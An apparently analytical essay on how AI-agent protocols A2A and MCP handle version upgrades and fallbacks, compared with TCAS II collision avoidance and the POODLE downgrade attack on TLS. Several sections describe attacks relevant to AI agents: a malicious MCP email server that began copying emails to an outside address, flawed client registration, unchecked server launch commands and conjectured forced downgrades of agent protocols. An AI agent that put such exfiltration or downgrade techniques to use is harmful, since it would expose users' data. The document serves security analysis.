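A client can upgrade to the new kit with little risk because it can still talk to both old and new servers. A server can also upgrade without losing partners, as long as it keeps version 0.3 switched on. Unlike the lone switcher in the model of tipping shares, neither side has to wait for a critical share of others to move. The translators, which the kits' maintainers wrote once for everyone, make this possible.

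Developers could upgrade only when a kit for their programming language was ready. The JavaScript kit for version 1.0 reached general release on 22 July, 132 days after the specification did. Meanwhile, a company with a Python server could have moved to version 1.0 while its JavaScript customers were still waiting for a stable kit. A2A now has kits in six languages, and they don't all come out together, so Ghumare advises developers to plan for delays of this length.

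Version 1.0 also ended a practice that had formed in use. Under version 0.3, servers tolerated agents that sent a quick message and then continued with updates on a task. The kits for version 1.0 treat this as an error. According to Ghumare, it is the most common reason agents break during the upgrade, and developers notice it only when the agent is running. A revision can therefore cause trouble even for developers who follow the list of renamed fields, if they relied on behavior that the old specification never promised.

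Outdated information adds to the confusion. Google's Gemini Enterprise, a platform companies use to manage agents, stores its own copy of each agent's card, which an operator has to update after an upgrade. Ghumare warns that most guides from 2025, including his own, are now wrong in their details. An undated reference page, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, describes a card with a single "url" field, so a developer could easily mistake the old layout for version 1.0. Clix's documentation appears to use lower-case state names such as "completed" for both versions, although the specification requires "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" in version 1.0. As a result, agents may use the same version number but different formats.

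#### When to drop the old version

Once most clients have upgraded, a supplier will want to stop maintaining version 0.3. To decide when, it can use the version header to count how many requests still come from old clients. An old client that is refused can't do any business with the supplier, so the old version is worth maintaining until only a small share of partners depend on it.

Those partners would still lose access, though A2A's revision rules give them some warning. When the maintainers rename a field, they should keep the old name until the next major version and publish instructions for the change. But the rules set no minimum time between major versions, so a developer can't tell from them how long an old agent will keep working.

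The specification also advises clients that need the latest features not to fall back to older versions automatically, because they could lose those features without noticing. Falling back can also be dangerous if an attacker can force a downgrade, a problem with a long history in web encryption.

### MCP's revision of July 2026

MCP uses dates instead of version numbers. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* explains that the date changes only when an update would break existing software. The latest version is 2026-07-28. Two systems that use the same version should therefore be able to work together, even if the maintainers have since made compatible changes to it.

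Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client and a server opened each session with a handshake in which they exchanged their versions and abilities. The July revision removes the handshake and the session. Instead, each request includes the client's version and abilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to keep information between requests, it gives the client a reference to send back with the next one.

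The change mainly benefits companies that run the same server on many computers. Before, each client had to keep returning to the computer that held its session, or the computers had to share a record of all sessions. Now any of them can answer any request, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports. Stating the version on each request also makes it easier to upgrade in stages. A company could upgrade half of its computers first, as long as each computer can still handle the version stated in the request.

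Old clients, however, still begin with the handshake. A server built only for the July revision cannot answer it, so a server that is to serve these clients must also support the old procedure. As with A2A's card, the maintainers changed the step in which the two sides find a common version.

Developers had some time to prepare. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) described a trial version of the revision on 27 May, two months before the final version. *MCP*, a page that reproduces the trial version's release note, warned that kits would adopt the revision at their own pace and that the previous version could stay in use for an undetermined time.

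MCP also gives notice before it drops features, and unlike A2A it measures the notice in months. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the July revision deprecates Roots, Sampling and Logging with a twelve-month window, so developers who use these features know roughly how long they have to replace them. For agents that companies install and then rarely update, a fixed period is more useful than a promise that lasts until the next major version, which could come at any time.

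#### A fallback that kept a security flaw alive

An earlier MCP revision shows why old options are hard to retire. In March 2025, the maintainers added an optional way for servers to check whether a client may use them. It relied on a method that lets unfamiliar clients register automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of servers that used such checks, in which 96.6% of those tested had a flaw in the registration method. Some flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access.

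The maintainers switched to a different method in November 2025, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. A server that offers both can therefore still have the old weakness. This is the main danger of a compulsory fallback. Every agent shares it, so a flaw in it affects them all, and removing it cuts off those that still depend on it.

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and the official kits start them with a command from a settings file. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that the kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers.

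Anthropic replied that this wasn't a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers should add their own protection. The repair would also have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developer published the right information, a burden that will grow with each new server.

### What is known about uptake

By February 2026, about 15 months after its launch, MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers, according to a count that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The internet took around two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. A2A's published figures are less precise. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that it is used in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. It also names Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud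 providers that have built A2A into their services.

These figures measure interest in the protocols, not adoption of the new versions. An organisation can support A2A and still run only version 0.3, and the count of MCP servers predates the July revision. Download figures don't establish adoption either. Fifteen other listed packages used A2A Protocol (2026), a package for the Go programming language, but such lists leave out private company software, where most purchasing agents would be.

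Version headers would give the best measure of adoption. If a few large cloud providers published the share of A2A requests for each version, developers could see when it was safe to drop version 0.3, and researchers could compare the spread with the tipping models.

The history of internet protocols suggests that the last users may take a very long time to switch. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still reaches only about half of internet users. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to its incompatibility with the old system, which made it expensive for anyone to move first. A2A's translators avoid that problem. Agents are also software, so their developers can replace them much faster than airlines can replace equipment in aircraft. Both are reasons to expect a quicker transition, but only for agents that someone still maintains.

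### Who may revise the core

A2A's steering committee votes on changes to its specification. In MCP, two lead maintainers have the final say. They serve for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. Below them, six core maintainers decide on technical matters. Bucknall and colleagues compare this arrangement with the governance of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most internet protocols, and of the software projects Kubernetes and PyTorch.

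| Body | Who leads it | How contributors can replace leaders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Leaders mostly serve two-year terms, and ten randomly drawn contributors appoint them | Twenty eligible contributors can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority of a randomly drawn committee |
| Kubernetes | A committee of seven, elected by active contributors | Elections for two-year terms |
| PyTorch | A lead maintainer | A large majority of core maintainers can remove the leader |
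| MCP | Two lead maintainers, appointed for life | No procedure |

Power is similarly concentrated within the Agentic AI Foundation. Its highest class of membership has eight places, which Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held since the start. Each of the eight appoints one member of the governing board, and the next class of members shares a single seat. Only the eight have representatives on the technical committee. For the first three years, those of the eight that contributed projects to the foundation can also veto changes to its charter.

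Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could use this power to favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or refuse a security measure that their employers don't want. Other developers would have no formal way to overrule the maintainers. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power.

Their second argument is that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads. Encryption for websites was technically ready by the late 1990s, but in 2017 half of the most popular sites still didn't use it by default. Certificates were expensive and difficult to install, and sites faced few consequences for going without them. Encryption became widespread only after a free service issued certificates, browsers warned users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest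 similar steps for MCP, such as free tools that scan servers and kits that warn users about unverified ones.

The A2A project had already taken a more favourable view of the foundation in August, arguing in its announcement that membership protects A2A from the constraints of a single vendor and lets the community shape its future. The first claim seems fair, since no company controls the foundation alone. But eight companies with permanent seats are a small group, and how A2A's own committee is governed matters more for the specification than the foundation's board does.

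Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that strong leadership may keep a fast-growing protocol coherent, and that the founders could share power later. They reply that almost none of the current arrangements has an end date. Another objection is that dissatisfied developers could start a rival protocol, but the companies that might support it already back MCP. A third is that participation in the IETF is also unequal, since the most active tenth of its contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards in the 2010s.

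They concede that concentrated control might improve security, because a few leaders can impose a fix that a large committee would argue over for years. MCP's July revision gives this some support. Its maintainers made a major incompatible change eight months after the previous version, and noze reports that they tightened the authorisation rules in three places. But the maintainers control only the specification, not the servers already in use, as the old registration method shows. Bucknall and colleagues have shown that the conditions for a lasting security problem exist in MCP, but they haven't shown that the problem is already hard to fix.

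Who controls the core matters less when the core is smaller. Developers who disagree with A2A's committee can write an extension without its permission, and any two agents that support the extension can use it right away. This doesn't work for the parts that every agent shares, such as the format of the agent card, the version header and the default security settings. Those parts need the most accountable procedure, and rival versions of them would do the most damage.

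### What the messages leave open

A2A and MCP mostly regulate messages. When the supplier's agent marks a task as "completed", it does so by its own judgement, and the protocol gives the hospital no way to dispute it. A request to cancel an order may fail. If the hospital's agent gets no reply and sends the order again, the supplier's agent can check the message's identifier for a duplicate, but it doesn't have to. The order could therefore be delivered twice even if both agents follow the specification.

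Asking questions is also optional, though A2A gives agents a way to ask. In one of the specification's examples, a client sends "Book me a flight", and the server pauses the task to ask where the traveller wants to go. This only works if the server detects that information is missing, and the core doesn't require it to check.

MCP's specification does include some rules about conduct, such as requiring users' explicit consent to what an agent does with their data. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that it leaves developers and users to enforce this. A server can follow the message format perfectly and still harm its users. Bucknall and colleagues also describe an unofficial MCP server for sending emails that worked as expected for 15 versions, then began copying every email to an outside address.

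The two hospitals from the beginning could both use A2A and still place their joint order twice. Each order would be a valid message to a supplier that supports the protocol. An extension could prevent this in the following way:

1. Each hospital's agent lists the joint-order extension on its card.
2. One agent proposes a joint order and names the hospital that will place it.
3. The other agent confirms, and its reply lists the extension as active.
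4. The named hospital places the order. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, each hospital buys its own gloves.

A2A could carry all of these messages without changes to its core. But the last rule matters most when the other agent doesn't support the extension. That agent may ignore the extension, read the proposal as ordinary text, and place the joint order under its own rule. Protecting the hospitals in that case would require putting "each buys its own unless both have confirmed" in the core, which every agent has to follow.

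## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Aviation has long had a compulsory rule about behaviour, which A2A lacks. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate by radio which aircraft will climb and which will descend.

TCAS II is a fallback for when both air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep aircraft apart. It works without the controllers' equipment or the aircraft's own navigation system. Four companies make the units. According to the reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, their products differ slightly but use the same logic for avoiding collisions and coordinating with other aircraft, and they must meet common standards before regulators certify them.

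A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for such a system. A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes several designs from the 1960s and 1970s that worked in staged tests. But they would have caused too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports, and each protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. TCAS II instead relies on transponders, the radio devices with which aircraft answer controllers' radar. How much it can do depends on what the other aircraft carries:

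| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS II can do |
|---|---|
| TCAS II | Tell the pilots to climb or descend, in coordination with the other unit |
| A transponder that reports altitude | Tell the pilots to climb or descend, without coordination |
| A transponder that doesn't report altitude | Warn the pilots that there is traffic nearby |
| No working transponder | Nothing |

An airline that installed TCAS II early gained some protection even if nobody else had it. In the model of tipping shares, by contrast, the first agent to switch loses something at almost every meeting. Governments made TCAS II compulsory anyway. The US Congress acted after a 1986 collision over California, and by the end of 1993 airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it in US airspace. Europe began to require it in 2000.

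### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two airliners with TCAS II are flying towards each other at the same altitude, somewhere above 20,000 feet.

1. Each unit keeps querying nearby transponders. It works out the other aircraft's distance and altitude from the replies, then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until they are closest.
2. When about 48 seconds are left, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
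3. At about 35 seconds, the unit calculates how far apart the aircraft would end up if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
4. It sends its choice to the other unit in the form of a restriction. For example, a unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. It repeats this message every second.
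5. The other unit checks for such a message before it makes its own choice, and takes the opposite direction.
6. The pilots hear "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which is called a resolution advisory. The system expects them to react within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute.
7. When the danger has passed, they hear "clear of conflict" and return to the altitude their controller assigned.

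One unit usually decides slightly before the other, so step 5 is enough. Occasionally both decide at the same moment and choose the same direction. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the unit with the higher address then reverses its choice. This rule is as arbitrary as the choice between clockwise and anti-clockwise in a social law, but it always resolves the conflict without negotiation.

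The units coordinate only the vertical direction. Each unit separately calculates how fast its own aircraft should climb or descend and whether that rate should increase later. The designers can therefore change most of the system without altering the part that two aircraft must share.

The FAA reports safety studies in which TCAS II reduced near-collisions by more than 90%. The studies also predicted that it would cause a few near-collisions. TCAS II depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and on pilots responding as its designers expected.

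### Two authorities at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both aircraft had TCAS II units from the same manufacturer, and both units gave the correct instructions. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

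Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under a controller in Zurich. His colleague was resting, so he was working at two screens alone, and a third aircraft approaching to land took up most of his attention. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
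| 21:34:56 | "Climb, climb", just as the crew begins to descend | "Descend, descend", which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent", which the crew follows |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller, who doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb", but the crew keeps descending | |
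| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its unit issued an instruction to descend, and no tie-break was needed. The Tupolev's unit issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Either authority would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The two TCAS II units had coordinated their instructions, so if both crews had obeyed them, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have averted the collision if TCAS II had not reacted, since the Boeing would then have stayed level. The crews miscoordinated because they followed different rules, which each made sense but together sent both aircraft down.

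The controller couldn't correct the mistake because he didn't know that the Boeing was descending on its unit's instructions. The units sent nothing to his screen, so he depended on a radio report from the crew. The report came 23 seconds after the instruction to descend and partly overlapped with a call from the third aircraft on another frequency.

TCAS II couldn't correct it either. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set such conditions because frequent reversals could make pilots lose trust in the system. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate, so they never met the conditions.

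### Which instruction takes priority

The BFU found that the rules did not make clear what a crew should do when its unit and its controller disagreed. Several documents touched on the question, including some from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards:

| Document | What pilots could read in it | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's rules of the air | They may break right-of-way rules to follow TCAS II | It didn't require them to follow it |
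| ICAO's procedures for aircraft operations | They keep their "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict | It left the decision to them |
| ICAO's annex on technical equipment | They must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory | The rule was clear, but in a document that mainly holds technical specifications |
| The manufacturer's guide | TCAS II is a backup to air traffic control | It seemed to give controllers priority, though another passage told pilots to follow the unit |
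| The Tupolev's flight manual | Following controllers' instructions is one of the most important ways to avoid collisions | It gave controllers priority |

In a leaflet, the European aviation authorities told pilots to follow their unit in such a conflict, but the leaflet was not legally binding on either aircraft.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO has since changed its procedures to require this. Pilots must also never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. This second rule is probably more important, because the other aircraft's manoeuvre still works if a crew ignores its advisory and stays level, but a crew that goes the wrong way cancels it out.

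In the US, controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it, but they still depend on that report. The BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically, and TCAS II can now transmit them to the ground. However, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, ICAO has no provisions for how controllers should use the transmitted advisories.

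The two hospitals' purchasing agents could face the same conflict. Suppose no confirmation of a joint order arrives, so each agent falls back to buying gloves for its own hospital. A manager at the larger hospital, who knows only that the hospitals planned to pool their orders, tells the agent there to buy for both. If it obeys, both agents buy gloves for the smaller hospital. A core should therefore specify what happens when the fallback conflicts with a person's instruction, and require agents to tell the people in charge of them when they have fallen back.

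TCAS II takes priority over controllers because there are about 35 seconds left and doing nothing may be fatal. A purchasing agent usually has time to ask, so I don't think its fallback rule has to take priority over people in the same way. A reasonable rule would let a person stop the agent at any time, but make the agent check with its counterpart before doing anything the fallback rule forbids.

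### Revising TCAS II while old units stay in service

Engineers have revised TCAS II several times. Most of the reasons came from watching it in use:

| Version | Standard published | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | September 1989 | First version in regular service |
| 6.04a | May 1993 | Unnecessary alerts, especially at low altitude |
| 7.0 | December 1997 | Aircraft changed altitude by more than expected, which disrupted controllers' work |
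| 7.1 | June 2008 | Weak reversals and an instruction that pilots misunderstood |

Before version 6.0, an airline tried a prototype on scheduled flights for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots. Observers could see what instructions the crew would have received, without anyone acting on them. Developers of AI agents could test a new fallback in the same way, by recording what it would have done while agents continue to use the old one.

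Version 7.1 corrected the weakness in reversals by recognising when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending with little height between them, as happened at Überlingen and in a near-collision over Japan in 2001. In both cases, a crew had manoeuvred against its advisory, so the new version also protects people when a crew doesn't follow the rule.

The other fault was in the wording. Pilots who were climbing or descending too fast heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce vertical speed, but some pilots increased it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". This often restricts pilots more than necessary, since the old instruction might have allowed a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, but it makes it clear that they must reduce vertical speed. In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's terms, the new rule is simpler and more restrictive.

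The change took a long time to reach every aircraft. The standard came seven years after the near-collision over Japan. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) then made version 7.1 compulsory, with deadlines of 1 March 2012 for new aircraft and 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen, for existing ones. The regulation applies to turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or can carry more than 19 passengers, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that this includes some registered outside the EU.

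Old and new units were both in use for much of that time. They could still coordinate because the versions are backwards compatible, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014). A2A's first major revision, by contrast, changed the card that old agents had to read before they could find a common version.

The FAA's description of reversals shows that a new TCAS II feature can work with older versions. Version 7.0 introduced reversals between two aircraft that both have TCAS II. The unit with the lower address can start a reversal if it has version 7.0 or later. It signals the other unit, which reverses too, whatever its version. An aircraft with version 6.04a could therefore take part in a reversal that its own unit could not have started.

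This arrangement has no tipping share. Let *x* be the share of aircraft with the new version, and suppose that addresses and versions are unrelated. Both aircraft in an encounter have the new version with probability *x*². Exactly one has it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), and in half of these cases it is the one with the lower address. Reversals are therefore possible in a share

*x*² + *x*(1 − *x*) = *x*

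of encounters. When 10% of aircraft have the new version, 10% of encounters benefit, and each further aircraft adds about as much as the one before. "Level off" is even easier to introduce, because it helps the aircraft that has it whatever the other one carries.

This arithmetic shows how quickly the benefit spreads but not how many collisions it prevents. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, tested the new version in the FAA's computer model of close encounters before Europe required it. The FAA's figure of less than 10% is for TCAS II as a whole, so it doesn't show how much extra risk the old units posed during the transition. Compatible messages kept the units from choosing the same direction, but aircraft with version 7.0 still had the faults version 7.1 was meant to fix.

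### A new way of deciding

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, reaches decisions differently from TCAS II, which projects the paths of both aircraft and compares the results with fixed thresholds. ACAS Xa, the variant for large airliners, uses the other aircraft's likely positions and the probability of each to choose the best course of action. FlightGlobal identifies this method as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical way to choose actions when their results are uncertain.

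The main benefit is fewer unnecessary alerts. Aviation authorities want to let aircraft fly closer together in some airspace, and TCAS II would sound too many alarms there. A variant, ACAS Xo, adds modes for aircraft that are close on purpose, such as those approaching parallel runways.

ACAS Xa still coordinates with other aircraft through messages compatible with TCAS II. If one unit selects a climb, the other requires only the instruction to descend, not the calculation behind it. Because the systems had to share only these messages, the designers could replace nearly all of the logic that selects an advisory without requiring every airline to switch at once.

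The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revised version of ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS II, with TCAS II version 7.1 in simulated encounters that represent about thirty billion flight hours. No comparable test exists for the fallback rules of AI agents, though simulating encounters between agents would cost much less than test flights.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* brought ACAS Xa and Xo into the international standards from 3 November 2022. In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has allowed aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system to use either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1 since 10 March 2025. Airlines don't have to switch, and the permission doesn't show how many have. As of April 2025, no ACAS X variant other than Xa had approval for European airspace, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS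 Guide* (2025).

### Why it is easier for aircraft

An arbitrary tie-break is enough for aircraft because nobody on board gains from a collision. Pilots may dislike an unnecessary manoeuvre, but they have no reason to insist on climbing when the other aircraft is climbing too. In the Scheduling Game, each player wanted a different slot, and a tie-break by address would have favoured the same one every time they met. The loser would have had a reason to get a new address or ignore the rule. A purchasing agent might also gain from giving false information, whereas a pilot who reported a false altitude would endanger his own aircraft.

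Regulators certify every collision avoidance unit and can keep aircraft without one out of their airspace. No authority does this for AI agents. A2A's steering committee can change the specification, but it can't stop a developer from running an agent that ignores the specification. Certification also sets an end date for the old version, while A2A's rules set none.

The decision in TCAS II is unusually narrow. Two units choose between up and down, using measurements of the same two aircraft, and the encounter is over within a minute. By contrast, two hospitals may disagree about quantities, prices and deliveries, possibly without noticing. A core for AI agents could copy TCAS II most closely where the choice is just as simple, such as which of two agents places an order when both are about to.

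## Forced fallback in web encryption

An attacker on the web may cause a failure on purpose, whereas nobody on board an aircraft wants the failure that makes TCAS II take over. The attacker does this because the two systems trying to connect may respond by switching to an older, weaker protocol. Attackers can therefore exploit a fallback that engineers added for compatibility.

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS) so that nobody in between can read or alter it. In 1999, TLS 1.0 replaced version 3.0 of the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which came out in 1996. In October 2014, researchers at Google showed that an attacker could still force up-to-date browsers and websites back to SSL 3.0 and steal information from the connection, an attack they named POODLE.

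### Why browsers retried with older versions

In TLS 1.2 and earlier versions, a browser and a server agree on a version like this:

1. The browser states the highest version it supports, such as TLS 1.2.
2. The server replies with the highest version it supports up to that limit, such as TLS 1.0.
3. Each side checks a code calculated from all the messages so far. If someone has changed "TLS 1.2" to "SSL 3.0" on the way, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

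Some faulty servers broke off the connection when a browser named a protocol version they didn't know, instead of replying with an older one. Browser makers worked around this by having browsers retry with lower and lower versions, down to SSL 3.0. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call these retries a "downgrade dance".

The code in step 3 can't detect a downgrade caused by retries, because it covers only one attempt. In each retry, the browser itself names a lower version as its highest. The server answers correctly, the codes match, and neither side detects that both support a higher version.

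The retries were a convention that browser makers adopted, outside TLS's version negotiation, because it worked. It was hard to abandon because a browser that stopped retrying would have failed to open sites that other browsers could open. The operators of faulty servers also had little reason to repair them as long as browsers kept retrying. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, wrote in ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) that the practice was "enshrined long ago and we're stuck with it".

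### What POODLE showed

The attacker must be able to interfere with traffic between the browser and the site. By making the first connection attempts fail, the attacker can make the browser fall back to SSL 3.0 even if both sides support TLS 1.2. SSL 3.0 doesn't specify the contents of the filler that completes an encrypted message, so the receiver can't check it for tampering. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this gap to recover cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, and experimented with a working prototype. TLS specifies the filler's contents, which stops the attack.

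Figures from Mozilla (2014), the maker of Firefox, show how little people still used SSL 3.0 and how many systems supported it anyway:

| Measure in October 2014 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Firefox's encrypted connections that used SSL 3.0 | About 0.3%, or millions a day |
| Top million web domains that relied on it in some way | About 0.42%, or 4,200 |
| Websites that allowed it | Almost all |
| Current browsers open to the attack | All |

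The earlier calculation of when an agent can drop an old convention counted only the upkeep. Here, supporting SSL 3.0 for 0.3% of connections also exposed the other 99.7%. Suppose that losing an old connection costs 1, and that continued support costs each of the other connections *h* on average. Switching SSL 3.0 off is then worthwhile when

0.997*h* > 0.003, that is, when *h* is above about 0.003.

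So the change would have been justified even if the average harm to a modern connection were only about 1/330 of the harm of losing an old one. But users are much more likely to notice a site that won't open than a security risk. According to Princeton CITP's *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security*, browser makers delayed to avoid cutting users off from outdated servers. The week after the disclosure, Firefox was still the only major browser with definite plans to drop SSL 3.0.

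Langley's *The POODLE bites again* (ImperialViolet, 2014) reports that Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 on 18 November, 35 days after the disclosure, and that Firefox dropped it on 1 December. Browser makers had kept the old version for 15 years, but they acted within weeks once researchers had demonstrated the harm. Langley still expected a "long tail" of servers that nobody would update.

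### A signal that marks a retry

Disabling SSL 3.0 everywhere would have stopped the attack at once, but Möller (2014) warned in *This POODLE bites* that this would cause significant compatibility problems. He recommended a signal that he and Langley had already designed, which lets newer servers refuse the fallback while keeping it available for old ones.

The IETF published the design as RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a marker to its opening message. If the server supports a higher version than the one the browser named, it refuses the connection with a specific error. Otherwise it continues as usual. The marker is formatted as an extra entry in the browser's list of encryption methods, so older servers can skip it.

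The signal works only if both sides know it. If the browser and the server both support TLS 1.2 and an attacker forces a retry with SSL 3.0, the result is as follows:

| | Server knows the marker | Server doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser sends the marker | The server refuses | The downgrade succeeds |
| Browser doesn't send it | The downgrade succeeds | The downgrade succeeds |

If half of all browsers and half of all servers adopt the marker independently, it protects only a quarter of connections. The reversal feature in TCAS II brought benefits faster because only one of the two aircraft needed the new version. Google avoided the problem for its own traffic because it controlled both Chrome and its servers, which had supported the marker since February 2014, eight months before the disclosure.

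The marker can also block connections when nobody is attacking. A brief network fault may lead the browser to retry with a lower version, and an up-to-date server will refuse that retry. The browser should then try its highest version again.

A company with many servers faces a harder problem. Suppose it has upgraded half of them and the rest are faulty. A browser that fails to connect to a faulty server may retry with the marker and reach an upgraded one, which refuses the connection because it supports a newer TLS version than the retry offers. Moeller and Langley therefore advise upgrading in two steps. The company first installs the new software everywhere with the new TLS version switched off, then switches that version on once no faulty servers remain.

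RFC 7507 also allows browsers to omit the marker when the older version is still secure enough. Soon after a new version comes out, for example, connecting with the previous one may be better than not connecting. The RFC strongly recommends the marker for fallback to SSL 3.0. Two systems therefore need stricter control over a fallback when it can do more damage.

### The ban on SSL 3.0

The marker did not protect systems that supported only SSL 3.0. Langley considered making SSL 3.0 safer by changing how browsers split up their messages. This change would have complied with the specification, but a similar fix for an earlier attack had also complied and was still "very painful" to introduce. He expected the same trouble again, so he concentrated on removing the fallback.

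In June 2015, the IETF banned SSL 3.0 in RFC 7568, *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015). The RFC forbids browsers to offer SSL 3.0 and servers to select it. A system that receives an opening message with this version must send an error and close the connection. The ban came 19 years after SSL 3.0 was released and 16 years after its replacement was released.

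Barnes and colleagues explain that SSL 3.0 could not be repaired because it has no way to add extensions, which TLS had used to fix several of the same flaws. The designers of a minimal core should learn from this, because they may be unable to repair a core that is too small to extend.

The ban depends on developers and operators complying, since the IETF can't switch off anyone's server. Complying also meant shutting out users of Internet Explorer 6, the only remaining browser without support for TLS 1.0. Mozilla conceded that sites with many of these visitors might have to keep SSL 3.0 for a while.

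Chrome's developers spread the disruption over two steps. They first removed the retries, a change that affected only servers that couldn't negotiate properly. Servers that negotiated SSL 3.0 correctly could still use it until a later release removed it. Langley warned their operators that this might happen in about three months.

Even a complete ban may leave old code in use. The filler that TLS requires is also valid in SSL 3.0, so a program could process TLS messages with its old SSL 3.0 code, as ImperialViolet pointed out that December. If that code doesn't check the filler, the program's TLS connections have the same weakness as SSL 3.0.

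### Downgrade protection in TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 removes the original reason for retrying, which was that some servers broke off at an unfamiliar version number. Its designers couldn't repair every such server, so they changed what browsers send. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, published by the IETF (current edition July 2026), requires the old version field to always contain the number for TLS 1.2. The browser lists the versions it supports in an extension, which older servers ignore. A faulty server therefore receives what looks like an ordinary TLS 1.2 message and answers it. The revisions of A2A's card and MCP's handshake didn't preserve the opening step for old systems in this way.

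The second measure lets the browser detect a forced downgrade. It works like this:

1. An attacker makes the browser's first attempt fail, and the browser retries with TLS 1.2.
2. The server supports TLS 1.3 but has to answer with TLS 1.2. It writes a fixed marker into the last eight bytes of a random number that it sends to the browser. (The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD".)
3. The browser finds the marker, which means that the server supports TLS 1.3 too, and ends the connection.

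The attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed, because the server signs the random number. This assumes that both sides support TLS 1.3 and use temporary keys. In an older method called static RSA, the server doesn't sign the number, so the marker gives no protection. The IETF describes the protection as limited.

The Moeller and Langley signal is now obsolete, and the IETF forbids every version below TLS 1.2. If version negotiation had been reliable from the start, browser makers would not have needed retries or a signal to prevent their misuse.

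### Downgrade risks for AI agents

*The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026) tested what agent protocols do when two sides claim different versions. The next table separates its results from attacks that seem possible but that its tests did not demonstrate.

| Protocol | What the tests showed | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Old and new clients refuse an unknown version. After a garbled reply, the new client tries the older handshake once. | An attacker could garble the reply to force the older handshake |
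| A2A | The client states its own version on each request, whatever the server's card claims | Someone who removed that statement could make the server assume version 0.3 |
| ACP, another agent protocol | Messages contain no version signal | A downgrade could go unnoticed |

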